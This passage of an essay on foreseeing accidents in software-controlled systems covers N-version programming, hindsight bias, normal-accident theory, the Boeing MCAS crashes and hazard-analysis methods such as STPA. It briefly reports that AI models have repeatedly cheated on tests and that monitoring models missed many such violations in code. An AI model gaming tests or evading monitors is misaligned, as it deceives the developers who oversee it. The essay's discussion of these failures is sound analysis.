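2. The 27 programs form 351 pairs, so at least two programs should fail together on about 170 of the million inputs.
3. Knight and Leveson observed this on 1,255 inputs.

They used each program's own failure rate, which makes the expected number even lower, and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. On some inputs, eight programs failed. If programs failed independently at the average rate, the chance of that happening even once in a million inputs would be less than one in a trillion.

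The extra programs were still useful. When three programs vote, the group fails if at least two of them fail. The average failure rate for groups of three was 0.00004, about 18 times lower than for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been nearly 500 times lower than for a single program.

In their later *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson explain that many of the faults in the students' programs looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code, but caused failures on the same inputs. When they asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) modeled these joint failures and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would probably do little to prevent them.

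Knight and Leveson suspect that the cases programmers tend to overlook are also the ones people tend to leave out of tests. They cite another experiment in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several programs fail together.

Overconfidence doesn't explain these results, because most of the programs did better than the students expected. The students' estimates of their programs' reliability ranged from 75% to 100%. Programmers can underestimate how reliable a program is and still not know which inputs will make it fail.

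The experiment started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of using several versions of a program, and his former students. They called the programming process casual and the acceptance tests too small, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

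Knight and Leveson replied that this was the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also said that their critics had published no test of independence, and that the programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. NASA organised another experiment with 20 programs and about 921,000 inputs. The researchers who analysed it, including one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

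Knight and Leveson make the stronger case on independence, even allowing for this account of the dispute being their own. The size of the effect is much less certain. In their experiment, groups of three programs failed about 27 times as often as the simplified calculation predicts, but the same calculation for the NASA programs gives a factor of only about two. A second opinion may therefore help a lot or only a little, depending on the problem and the people, and nobody can tell which from the number of reviewers.

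### Facts that somebody else knows

Adding programmers doesn't help if none of them has been told the relevant fact. Robyn Lutz studied this problem in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993) by examining 387 software errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. About half were safety-related.

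The safety-related errors came mostly from written requirements that differed from what the spacecraft needed, or from developers misunderstanding how their software connected with the rest of the system. Coding mistakes confined to a single module were rare, partly because earlier tests of the separate modules had presumably removed most of the simple mistakes. Lutz's sample therefore favours errors that appear only when engineers put the parts together. Her results show which errors remained after the usual checks, but not what share of all programming errors are misunderstandings.

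Division of labour makes such misunderstandings likely. In a robot cell, the manufacturer knows how quickly the arm can brake, the plant's engineers know where the steel posts are, and the night shift knows how castings jam. Each group passes on what it thinks the others need, but it has to know something about their work to judge that. The Mars Polar Lander's programmers never learned of the false touchdown signals that its test engineers had found.

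The programmer is even less likely to learn of a maintenance worker's shortcut. She typically sets up the cell, watches it run normally and leaves for the next job. Workers develop the shortcut later, once they have learned where the parts stick and how long the official procedure takes. They have good reason to keep quiet about it because it breaks a rule, and as long as it works, there is no accident report. The programmer may therefore have seen hundreds of normal cycles and no jams, although deaths during maintenance make up a large part of the record.

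Her usual sources won't correct this. Jönsson and Lindvall report that developers who want to know what a change will affect mostly ask knowledgeable colleagues, and after that they read the source code. They distrusted the design models and preferred the code because it is "always up-to-date". But even up-to-date code contains nothing about the gap beside the press or the person who squeezes through it.

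### Unable to foresee, or no reason to look?

The programmer would probably have learned about the shortcut if she had spent an hour with the night shift. Her case differs from one in which nobody could have known, although in both cases the programmer may say she never thought of the accident.

The sociologist Robert Merton discussed similar differences in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He wrote about people and policies, but his five causes also apply well to machines. The examples in the table are not Merton's.

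| Cause | What happens | Example with a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | People lack a relevant fact | The lander's programmers don't know about the false signals |
| Error | People assume that what worked before will work again | Engineers reuse Ariane 4's software on a faster rocket |
| Immediate interest | People want the intended result so much that they ignore other effects | A manager who needs the line running starts it before the guards are finished |
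| Basic values | People feel bound to act in a certain way whatever follows | A programmer thinks it her duty to implement the requirements and never questions them |
| Self-defeating prediction | A prediction changes behaviour and so turns out wrong | People hear that a vehicle always stops for them and begin to step in front of it |

Merton held that acting on incomplete knowledge can be reasonable, because finding things out takes time and energy that people need for other work. This suggests judging a programmer's oversight by who had the missing fact and how much time and effort asking them would have taken.

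An engineer could not have foreseen an effect if nobody had the fact needed to predict it, or if working out that fact would have taken more time than anyone had. In other cases, she could have obtained the fact, but nothing in her task gave her a reason to ask for it. For example, engineers could have obtained Ariane 5's trajectory, since the project partners had it and deliberately left it out of the specification.

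Having no reason to look for a problem may excuse the programmer, but it raises the question of whether whoever arranged her work is responsible. A company that never sends its programmers to talk to maintenance staff makes it very likely that they won't ask about jams.

Immediate interest or basic values can lead someone to give no weight to a relevant fact even when they know it, so more information would not necessarily help.

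Self-defeating predictions can also be useful. If an engineer warns that a worker could reach past the fence and the company closes the gap, the accident she predicted doesn't happen, and no accident record shows that she was right.

### Does the harm only look obvious afterwards?

*Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, describes experiments that give people a reason to distrust the feeling they often have, when reading about these accidents, that the danger was obvious.

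Fischhoff had people read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who weren't told how it ended gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those who were told that the British had won gave it about 57%. He told other groups that one of the other outcomes had occurred, and each group rated the outcome it was given as more likely than the uninformed group had. In another experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, but they could not put the knowledge aside.

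An investigator who knows that a robot crushed a man against a post is like the people in the experiment who knew who had won. The post now looks like the most important object in the room, but before the accident it was one fixture among many. An expert's statement that "anyone could have seen it" is therefore weak evidence that the accident was foreseeable, even if the expert is sincere. Knowing the outcome raised the average estimate by 23 percentage points but did not make people certain. The experiment implies that memory and later judgment are poor ways to find out whether an accident was foreseeable, not that any particular accident was unforeseeable.

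Documents written before an accident are better evidence because hindsight could not have influenced them. Examples include Ariane's list of variables that might overflow, the lander's rule against using the leg sensors early, and the forklift maker's emergency-stop requirement.

But hindsight can affect which sentences an investigator picks out. Suppose a safety review lists 1,000 concerns and one of them comes true. Afterwards that concern looks like a clear warning that the company ignored, although at the time it may have had no higher priority than the other 999. A written warning proves that somebody thought of the effect. To judge whether the company should have acted on it, an investigator also needs to know how likely and how serious people thought the effect was when they wrote the warning, and how many similar concerns turned out to be harmless.

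### Who should have foreseen it?

Richard Epstein's *The Case of the Killer Robot* (1994) is a set of invented newspaper articles for teaching computer ethics. The robot, the companies and the death are all fictional, but the articles show how difficult it is to identify who should have put the relevant knowledge together when several people each had part of it.

The story begins when a prosecutor charges programmer Randy Samuels with manslaughter after an industrial robot kills its operator. Samuels had misread dots in a handwritten formula as bars, so his program used averages where it should have used rates of change. A physics professor looks at the code and declares him guilty.

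Later articles describe other people's roles. The division chief had demanded the software by 1 January, threatened to fire people if it was late, and added 20 programmers who knew little about robots. The project manager's background was in data processing. A tester admits that she faked test results to save her colleagues' jobs.

In *The Killer Robot Interface*, an interface expert reconstructs the operator's last minutes and blames the designer of his console. The error message appeared in green, which normally meant that all was well, and without the sound that accompanied every other error. The emergency stop required six menu choices, and the console did not register the operator's attempts to enter them because the number lock was on. Nobody had considered that he might need to run from the robot, and the workstation left him cornered.

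The expert concludes that the interface designer was guiltier than the programmer. Epstein is partly joking, since the expert finds the cause in his own speciality and advertises his forthcoming book along the way. But Epstein also has a serious point. Samuels could have prevented the death by reading the formula correctly, the tester by running honest tests, and the designer by providing a single stop button, so each can truthfully say that someone else could have prevented it too.

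Epstein's story works well as a teaching case, but it provides no evidence about real accidents because he decided in advance that everyone would contribute to the cause. One important difference from the best-documented robot deaths is that Samuels made a coding error, whereas the die-casting robot followed its program.

### Do AI assistants foresee more?

An AI assistant can read a whole program without getting tired, but researchers have largely not measured whether it traces effects better than a person does. A fair test could repeat the Ericsson study by giving developers and an assistant the same requirements and code, then comparing their predictions with the eventual changes. To measure foresight of harm, the test would also have to include dangers that depend on facts outside the code.

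In the closest results so far, monitoring models that Zhong and colleagues tested in 2025 missed many violations on large software projects. But those models were inspecting finished code for cheating, which is easier in some ways than predicting side effects, and no people did the same task for comparison.

Cheap AI-written code has also revived interest in the method that Knight and Leveson tested in 1986. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing several versions of a program used to be very expensive, and that people have begun experimenting with using language models to write them. Versions from a single model could well share more blind spots than the 27 students' versions did, because the same training produced them all. Versions from different models may share fewer, but those models learn from much of the same public code. Until someone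 counts the versions' shared failures on a large set of inputs, it isn't safe to multiply their separate failure rates.

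## Whether complexity or neglect explains the accidents

How to prevent the next accident depends on whether anyone could have foreseen the last one. A company that ignored a warning can learn to handle warnings better, but if nobody could have worked out the danger in advance, the company has to redesign the system or stop running it. Since the early 1980s, sociologists and engineers have argued about which kind of accident is typical of dangerous technologies. In this argument, neglect includes not only recklessness but also a company's failure to pass a crucial fact in its files to the person who needs it.

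### The case that some accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and published it in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, explains that the theory depends on two properties of a system. One is complex interaction, in which parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, in which parts are linked so that a disturbance can spread before anyone can intervene.

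A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its failure is easy to understand but hard to stop. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a teacher is absent, somebody else can take the class. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argues that sooner or later a few small failures there will combine in a way that nobody anticipated and spread faster than the operators can understand them. He calls this a normal accident because the possibility is built into the system, although it may be very rare.

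The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Coolant was escaping through a faulty valve, but readings from another part of the system suggested that the system was filling up. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, as they had been trained to do, and more than half the core melted.

Perrow doubts that extra safeguards can solve the problem, because they add parts that can also interact. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reject his overall conclusion but accept this point. They cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt.

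Perrow also sees a dilemma in how to organise the people. Tight coupling calls for quick central decisions, since only the top of the organisation sees the whole system, but complex interactions require that operators at the bottom be free to investigate anything odd they notice. He thinks it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to have both.

### The warnings at Three Mile Island

The same accident is a good example of neglect. An engineer at another utility had written a memo describing how operators might misread such a leak and reduce the cooling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received it in November 1977, and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, received it in April 1978. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had already made this mistake in September 1977, but their reactor was running at about 9% of capacity and they found the faulty valve before it did any damage.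 Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox then spent months trying to have a warning sent to other plants. A manager in another department eventually told one of their colleagues at the water cooler that there was no problem, but the colleague wasn't sure which problem he meant.

Perrow argues in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that the warnings stood out only in retrospect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received about 2,000 reports of significant events a year and had no reasonable system for analysing them. Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight support Perrow's suspicion of people who find the crucial memo afterwards. But the number of reports doesn't fully excuse the reactor's manufacturer, because its engineers had identified the danger before the accident and kept asking about it.

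Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, concludes that management failures readily explain the accident. This is a serious objection because Three Mile Island is Perrow's main example. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins adds that Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are ill-defined. He goes further in *Issues in safety science*, writing that the theory "fails to explain any real accident".

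Perrow concedes much of this, writing that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters were all clearly avoidable and that preventable accidents are vastly more frequent than normal ones. The dispute is therefore over whether a small class of accidents would remain if everyone took proper care. In *On the Edge*, Marcus and Nichols (1999) cite a considerable literature holding that organisations could have avoided many accidents by heeding warnings. They also remark that victims' lawyers invariably find a "smoking gun". If lawyers always find one, companies that never had an accident may have similar documents in their files.

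### Organisations with good records

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that could have failed disastrously but hadn't. They started with US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, and Karl Weick soon joined them.

Roberts reports in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the researchers found staff trained continuously. On the carriers, a second crew member watched what the first one did, and information travelled by several routes in case one failed. Decisions followed the hierarchy in routine work, but in an emergency they passed to whoever knew most, regardless of rank. If this shift works reliably, it answers Perrow's dilemma, because an organisation can be centralised at one moment and decentralised at the next.

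Roberts acknowledges that researchers still disagree on what a high-reliability organisation is, and that most studies pick organisations with good records. Suppose 100 plants hold daily safety meetings and 90 of them avoid accidents for other reasons. A researcher who visits only those 90 will find meetings at every safe plant, but would have found them at the other ten too.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, raise the more damaging objection that the Berkeley cases weren't tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can usually delay or divert a landing. On this reading, the good records support Perrow, who predicted trouble only where such slack is missing.

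On aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. This is safe at sea because there is little other traffic. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Even a well-trained pilot lacks the information to prevent this, so the runway procedures have to change.

### Testing both theories on nuclear weapons

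The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using formerly classified records of the US nuclear arsenal. The military had the backup systems, discipline and opportunities to learn from mistakes that should produce high reliability. Sagan still found a series of close calls, and *The limits of safety* (1993) concludes that these measures "have not produced a safe nuclear arsenal".

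One of his best-known cases is from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the linked alarm was wrongly wired and sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

Leveson and colleagues note that one could read such stories as proof of either luck or robust defences. The right reading depends on how likely each close call was to end in disaster, and nobody knows that. If there were 20 close calls, each with a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster in all of them would be 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%. At 10% each, it would be only 12%. The clean record is therefore some evidence against the 10% figure but hardly any against the 1% figure, and even a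 1% chance of an accidental nuclear explosion is alarming.

Sagan's explanation combines complexity with neglect. In *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract, he argues that backup devices create hidden shared failures, that tight coupling spreads them, and that the interests of groups within the military limit what it learns. Perrow welcomed this as an extension of his theory. Hopkins objects that adding interests and power replaces the theory instead of extending it. He seems right about the limits on learning, because an organisation that suppresses the lessons of a near miss has already been warned.

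### Accidents as a failure of control

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the main account of the Therac-25, thinks both camps wrongly assume that accidents begin with something failing. The Mars Polar Lander was lost even though its legs and software probably worked as specified. Reliable parts don't guarantee safety, since a chemical plant can poison people nearby while running without a fault. In her view, accidents happen because nobody adequately controls the interactions among parts, people and organisations.

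She and her colleagues accept that complexity makes accidents more likely, but think Perrow is wrong to treat redundancy as the only defence. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove connections, or block an unsafe action whatever its cause. Dulac and colleagues point out that a shipbuilder doesn't have to predict every way a ship might sink to provide lifeboats.

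The theory that accidents result from inadequate control is a good answer to the claim that unpredictable accidents can't be prevented. But after an accident, one can always say that control was inadequate, so the theory risks explaining every case equally well. It is testable only if engineers write down the necessary controls beforehand.

### Boeing's MCAS as a test case

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX involved software that did what its designers had specified. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people. A similar malfunction brought down a MAX in Ethiopia five months later and killed 157, as reported in HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

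The software, called MCAS, adjusted the aircraft's handling when its nose was too high. It relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the air meets the wing. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, events followed a loop:

1. The sensor in use, which a repair shop had calibrated wrongly, gave a reading about 21 degrees too high.
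2. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and pushed the nose down for up to about ten seconds.
3. The pilots raised the nose with switches on their control columns, which interrupted MCAS.
4. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS consulted the same sensor and pushed the nose down again.

The crew countered the stabiliser's movement more than 20 times before they lost control. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the movement within seconds, correct it, and cut power to the stabiliser's motor if it continued. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had eventually cut the power and landed safely, but did not fully report what had happened.

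According to Bellamy (2019), the official Indonesian report doesn't attribute the crash to a single cause. Its nine contributing factors, which World of Aviation reproduces, include the reliance on one sensor, the wrong assumptions about pilots, the miscalibration and the incomplete log entry. The Phnom Penh Post reported that the investigators also found that the flight manual and training left out MCAS.

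Boeing's staff had foreseen part of the danger and written about it, according to evidence the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS command and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it left the aircraft in service.

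Boeing apparently did not foresee how the effects of a sensor fault would combine in the cockpit. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had simulated an unwanted MCAS command, but not the sensor fault that would cause one. That fault also shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall and set off airspeed and altitude alerts. The Lion Air crew therefore faced several seemingly unrelated problems, when the test pilots had faced only one.

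The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the strongest evidence for Perrow's view. A feature meant to make the aircraft handle safely created a new kind of emergency, which confused the pilots and left them little time. But in his theory, a pure normal accident happens without production pressure or anyone doing anything seriously wrong. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with Airbus, and had a commercial reason to keep the MAX similar enough to older 737s that pilots wouldn't need simulator training. The second crash fits his theory even less well, because by then Boeing and the regulator knew how the feature could cause a crash.

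A high-reliability researcher would probably look first at the small failures that people let pass, such as the faulty sensor repair and the log entry that omitted the pilots' remedy. Better habits at Lion Air might have prevented the first crash, but they would not have removed the flaw from the other MAX aircraft.

Leveson's approach best explains the repair. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull. These limits work even if nobody predicts why a sensor will give a false reading. The original designers could have used them too, so it is hard to call the crashes inevitable. Hopkins's emphasis on management helps explain why an engineer's question in 2015 didn't lead to such limits. On the available evidence, neglect contributed more to the crashes than complexity did, although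 the neglect was much more dangerous because one false reading produced several alarms.

### Do more complex systems have more accidents?

If complexity makes accidents inevitable, complex industries should have more of them. Leveson and colleagues point out that the accident record doesn't match Perrow's chart of industries. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners crash very rarely, although he rated both as complex and tightly coupled. Mining, which he placed low on the chart, has historically been very dangerous. Perrow admits in a footnote that he may have inferred an industry's complexity partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the comparison circular.

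Airliners have become safer while the amount of software on board has grown enormously. In its yearly *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, Airbus sorts jets into four generations, from the first jets of the 1950s to those with fly-by-wire controls, in which computers carry out the pilots' commands and keep the aircraft within safe limits. Each generation has had a lower rate of fatal accidents per flight than the one before, and the rate for the fourth is less than a tenth of the rate for the first.

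Software did not necessarily cause the improvement. Engines, radar, weather forecasts, pilot training and accident investigation all improved too, and regulators learned from earlier crashes. Newer aircraft also tend to fly for richer airlines in countries with stricter oversight. In addition, Airbus puts the 737 MAX in the third generation, with older 737s, so its crashes don't raise the accident rate for fly-by-wire aircraft.

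More software can also make a system simpler in Perrow's sense. He describes the jet engine as less complex than the piston engine it replaced, and says that most systems become simpler or looser over time. A computer that prevents a stall may remove more dangerous interactions than it adds. On this reading, the airliner figures don't contradict his theory, but "complexity" becomes much harder to measure.

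A low accident rate is also little evidence about kinds of failure that haven't happened yet. The MAX had flown for more than a year before its first crash. Perrow reports that the US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as disastrous as the one at Bhopal, which killed thousands in 1984. None became another Bhopal because other conditions, such as a crowded neighbourhood nearby, were missing. Still, the airliner record rules out the simple prediction that more code must mean more deaths. Around 2000, Perrow expected that growth in air travel would guarantee catastrophic accidents every month, but in 2017 no commercial passenger jet had a fatal crash anywhere.

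Comparisons within one industry are more informative. Perrow says that a study of the petroleum industry by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, which measured complexity and coupling, supports his theory. Any such study has to separate complexity from size, since a more complex refinery may have more accidents simply because it has more pipes that can leak. The number of people killed by robots in the US has stayed roughly constant, but without figures on exposure to robots, this is weak evidence for either explanation.

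### Foreseeability and blame

In a negligence case, a court typically asks whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen the harm and taken precautions. It usually doesn't require the exact sequence of events to have been foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unlikely explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

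By that standard, Boeing could not excuse itself by saying that nobody had predicted the particular combination of alarms, because its staff had considered the broader danger of an unwanted nose-down command. The same reasoning would count against the Cruise staff who called the San Francisco accident unrealistic.

Perrow reports that owners avoid his label for accidents that nobody could have prevented, even though it might seem to excuse them. Using the label would amount to admitting liability, because others can blame a company for running a plant that it knows will eventually have an accident. Perrow wanted to stop people blaming front-line operators, and Hopkins observes that blaming management failures does this equally well.

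Blame is harder to assign when machines learn. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict what a learning machine will do after it has adapted to its surroundings. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that sometimes nobody can justly be blamed.

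The main reply is that releasing something unpredictable is a choice. A dog's owner can't predict which child it will bite, but can train it and keep it on a lead. Similarly, a company can limit what a learning machine can access, watch how it changes, and decline to sell it. Developers who have repeatedly seen their models cheat on tests can't plausibly claim that cheating was unforeseeable, even if each new trick surprises them.

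This reply closes much of the gap, but not all of it. It works best where the general kind of harm was known and somebody could have limited it at a reasonable cost. If a company took every sensible precaution and a new kind of harm still occurred, calling the release a choice doesn't show that it was the wrong one. Many people may also have contributed to the harm, none of them badly enough to deserve blame. A legislature can still require the company to compensate those harmed, through insurance or liability without fault, even if nobody is to blame.

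### What evidence would separate the positions

Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, notes that the core arguments between Perrow's followers and the high-reliability researchers have remained remarkably stable, and takes this as a sign of unresolved issues. One reason is that a good safety record can't refute Perrow's theory, as *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out. The paper adds that whether an accident counts as normal can depend on where one draws the system's boundary.

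Perrow and Leveson disagree less in practice than the titles of their works suggest. Both recommend simpler designs with looser coupling, and both know that these often reduce efficiency. They differ over whether engineers can make systems such as nuclear plants safe enough at a price people will pay. The answer depends partly on how much risk people should accept for cheaper electricity, which is a question of values.

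Perrow complains that when investigators find two conditions at an accident, they blame those conditions without looking at plants that had both but no accident. Researchers could avoid this by collecting every warning at, say, 100 refineries, having engineers rank the warnings by urgency, and following the plants for ten years. If most serious accidents came from highly ranked warnings that managers had ignored, Hopkins would be largely right. If they came from low-ranked warnings, or from combinations that nobody had listed, Perrow would have a much stronger case.

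To test whether complexity matters, researchers would have to measure it from a plant's design before looking at the plant's accidents, as Leveson and colleagues propose. To test the high-reliability practices, they would have to introduce them at some sites and not others, without choosing sites for their good records. Testing Leveson's own claim would require engineers to list the hazards and necessary controls before a system enters service. Researchers could then count how many later accidents involved listed hazards and how many involved hazards the engineers had missed.

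## Methods for finding harmful interactions in advance

Engineers in many industries have to list a system's hazards before it enters service. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports that more than 100 techniques exist for this, though analysts regularly use only a few. Each technique gives analysts a narrower question than "what could go wrong?" to ask about each part of a design, and the question they choose largely determines which harms they find.

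### What if this part fails?

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), an analyst works through a list of a system's parts and writes down how each could fail and what the failure would do to the rest of the system. She then rates each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three ratings to decide what to fix first.

In the imaginary robot cell, an arm fetches a casting whenever one breaks a photobeam. If the photobeam fails and always reports that nothing is there, the arm waits forever, which might rate 2 × 4 × 2 = 16. If it always reports a casting, the arm keeps reaching for castings that may not be there and could hit someone clearing the conveyor, which might rate 9 × 3 × 5 = 135. But the table has no row for the accident in which the arm struck a worker who had freed a jammed casting, because the photobeam had not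 failed.

Bell Laboratories developed *fault tree analysis* in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with a harm, asks what could cause it, joins the answers with AND and OR, and repeats the question for each answer until she reaches events that need no further explanation.

Suppose the harm is that the arm strikes a person. That requires a live arm AND a person within its reach, which can happen if someone opens the gate AND the interlock fails to stop the arm. If workers enter 200 times a year and the interlock fails once in 10,000 openings, someone encounters a live arm about once in 50 years. Now suppose that one entry in 100 is through the gap beside the press, where there is no interlock. That adds two encounters a year, 100 times as many as interlock failures cause, although no part has failed. The events in a fault tree don't have to be failures, so the tree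 can include the gap, but an analyst looking for failures may well stop at the interlock.

Thomas (2018), who teaches a newer method called STPA, illustrates the problem with the crash of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw in September 1993. The aircraft's software was designed to prevent reverse thrust in the air, and it relied on two signs of landing, a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear leg and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft touched down one side first in a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. Reverse thrust was unavailable for nine seconds, and by then the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. An FMEA of the load sensors would have covered the effects of a broken sensor, but these sensors correctly reported a light load. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

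### What if this flow is late or reversed?

In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team looks for possible deviations from intended operation, whatever their cause. The team goes through each flow in a plant drawing and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late". For a pipe that carries acid out of a tank, the team would use "reverse" to consider acid running back in.

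In the robot cell, the team could apply "late" to the flow of castings. A casting might be late because it has jammed, so the team would ask who frees it and where that person stands. If somebody in the room knows how the night shift clears jams, the answers would lead the team to the accident that the FMEA missed.

Researchers have adapted HAZOP to robots that share space with people. In *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) review one version based on task diagrams and find it highly relevant but demanding to use. They also describe an accident at a Moscow chess tournament, where a robot broke a seven-year-old's finger, reportedly after an inadequate risk assessment. Applying the HAZOP guide word "early" to the player's next move would at least have made a team discuss the possibility of a hand on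 the board during the robot's turn.

### Which commands are unsafe, and when?

Nancy Leveson, who sees accidents as failures of control, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In the *STPA Handbook*, she writes that the method covers both component failures and unsafe interactions among components that may all be working. The analyst examines commands instead of parts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that a command is unsafe only in a particular context. For example, starting a robot arm is harmless if the cell is empty.

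Suppose the company has closed the gap beside the press, so people now enter only through the gate. Opening the gate stops the arm. After a stop, somebody closes the gate and presses a reset button outside, and the controller sends the arm a restart command.

The analyst begins with the loss she wants to prevent, a person's death or injury. She defines the hazard as the arm being able to move while any part of a person is within its reach. Then she draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what sends commands and what information comes back.

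| From | To | Command or information |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Controller | Reset, stop, manual or automatic mode |
| Controller | Robot arm | Restart, move, stop |
| Sensors | Controller | Arm position, casting present, gate open or closed |
| Controller | Operator | Status light, error messages |

The table already reveals a problem, because nothing tells the controller whether a person is inside.

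Next she takes each command through the four unsafe forms that Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists. For the restart command, they might look like this:

| What the controller does | How it could hurt someone |
|---|---|
| Doesn't give the command | The stopped arm has pinned a worker, and nobody can move it away |
| Gives it when it shouldn't | The arm starts while someone is inside |
| Gives it too early, too late or out of order | The arm starts before the last person is clear |
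| Gives it for too long or too short a time | The restart signal stays on, so the arm starts by itself the next time the gate closes |

The first row shows that the analyst's definition of the hazard is incomplete. She defined it as an arm that can move near a person, but a worker pinned by the arm, like the operator at the die-casting company, needs it to move. So she adds a second hazard, an arm that traps a person and that nobody can move away.

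The last step is to work out how each unsafe command could come about. Thomas (2018), in *STPA intro*, describes a controller as choosing commands according to its "beliefs" about the process, which it forms from feedback and other information. In this cell, the belief that nobody is inside is just a stored value, which the program sets when the gate is closed and someone presses reset. The analyst looks for ways in which that value could be wrong. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, provides a list of possible causes to check, including missing or inaccurate feedback, changes over time, and poor communication between controllers. She might find these:

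- **Missing feedback.** Two people go in. One comes out, closes the gate and presses reset, and the controller has no signal from the other.
- **Inaccurate feedback.** The company adds a scanner at shin height, but a worker has climbed onto the conveyor frame, above its beam.
- **Changes over time.** A technician holds the gate switch closed with a magnet so that he can watch a fault, and forgets to remove it.
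- **Another controller.** The press has its own controller, which can also restart the arm after clearing a fault in the press.

None of these requires a broken part. The analyst also considers cases where the arm moves without a command, for instance because a hydraulic line has lost pressure. This covers the kind of failure that FMEA is good at finding.

She derives a requirement from these scenarios: *the controller must not restart the arm until it has evidence that nobody is within reach of any part of the robot. The evidence must date from after the last time anyone could have entered, and a closed gate does not count.* One way to meet this requirement is to have everyone who enters take a key from a panel outside, and to block the restart until every key is back. That works only if each person takes a key, so she has to analyse the new arrangement too.

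Analyzing only the restart command would miss the original jam, where the dangerous command was to drop to the conveyor. STPA therefore requires the same work for every command. This example is also easier than a real analysis because the accident record already shows where to look, so it can't prove that an analyst would have found these scenarios before anyone was hurt.

### Comparing the methods

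Abdulkhaleq and Wagner tested three of the methods on 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. They had two hours of training in each method and two hours to write a list of software safety requirements.

| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of all types of requirement | Average time |
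|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
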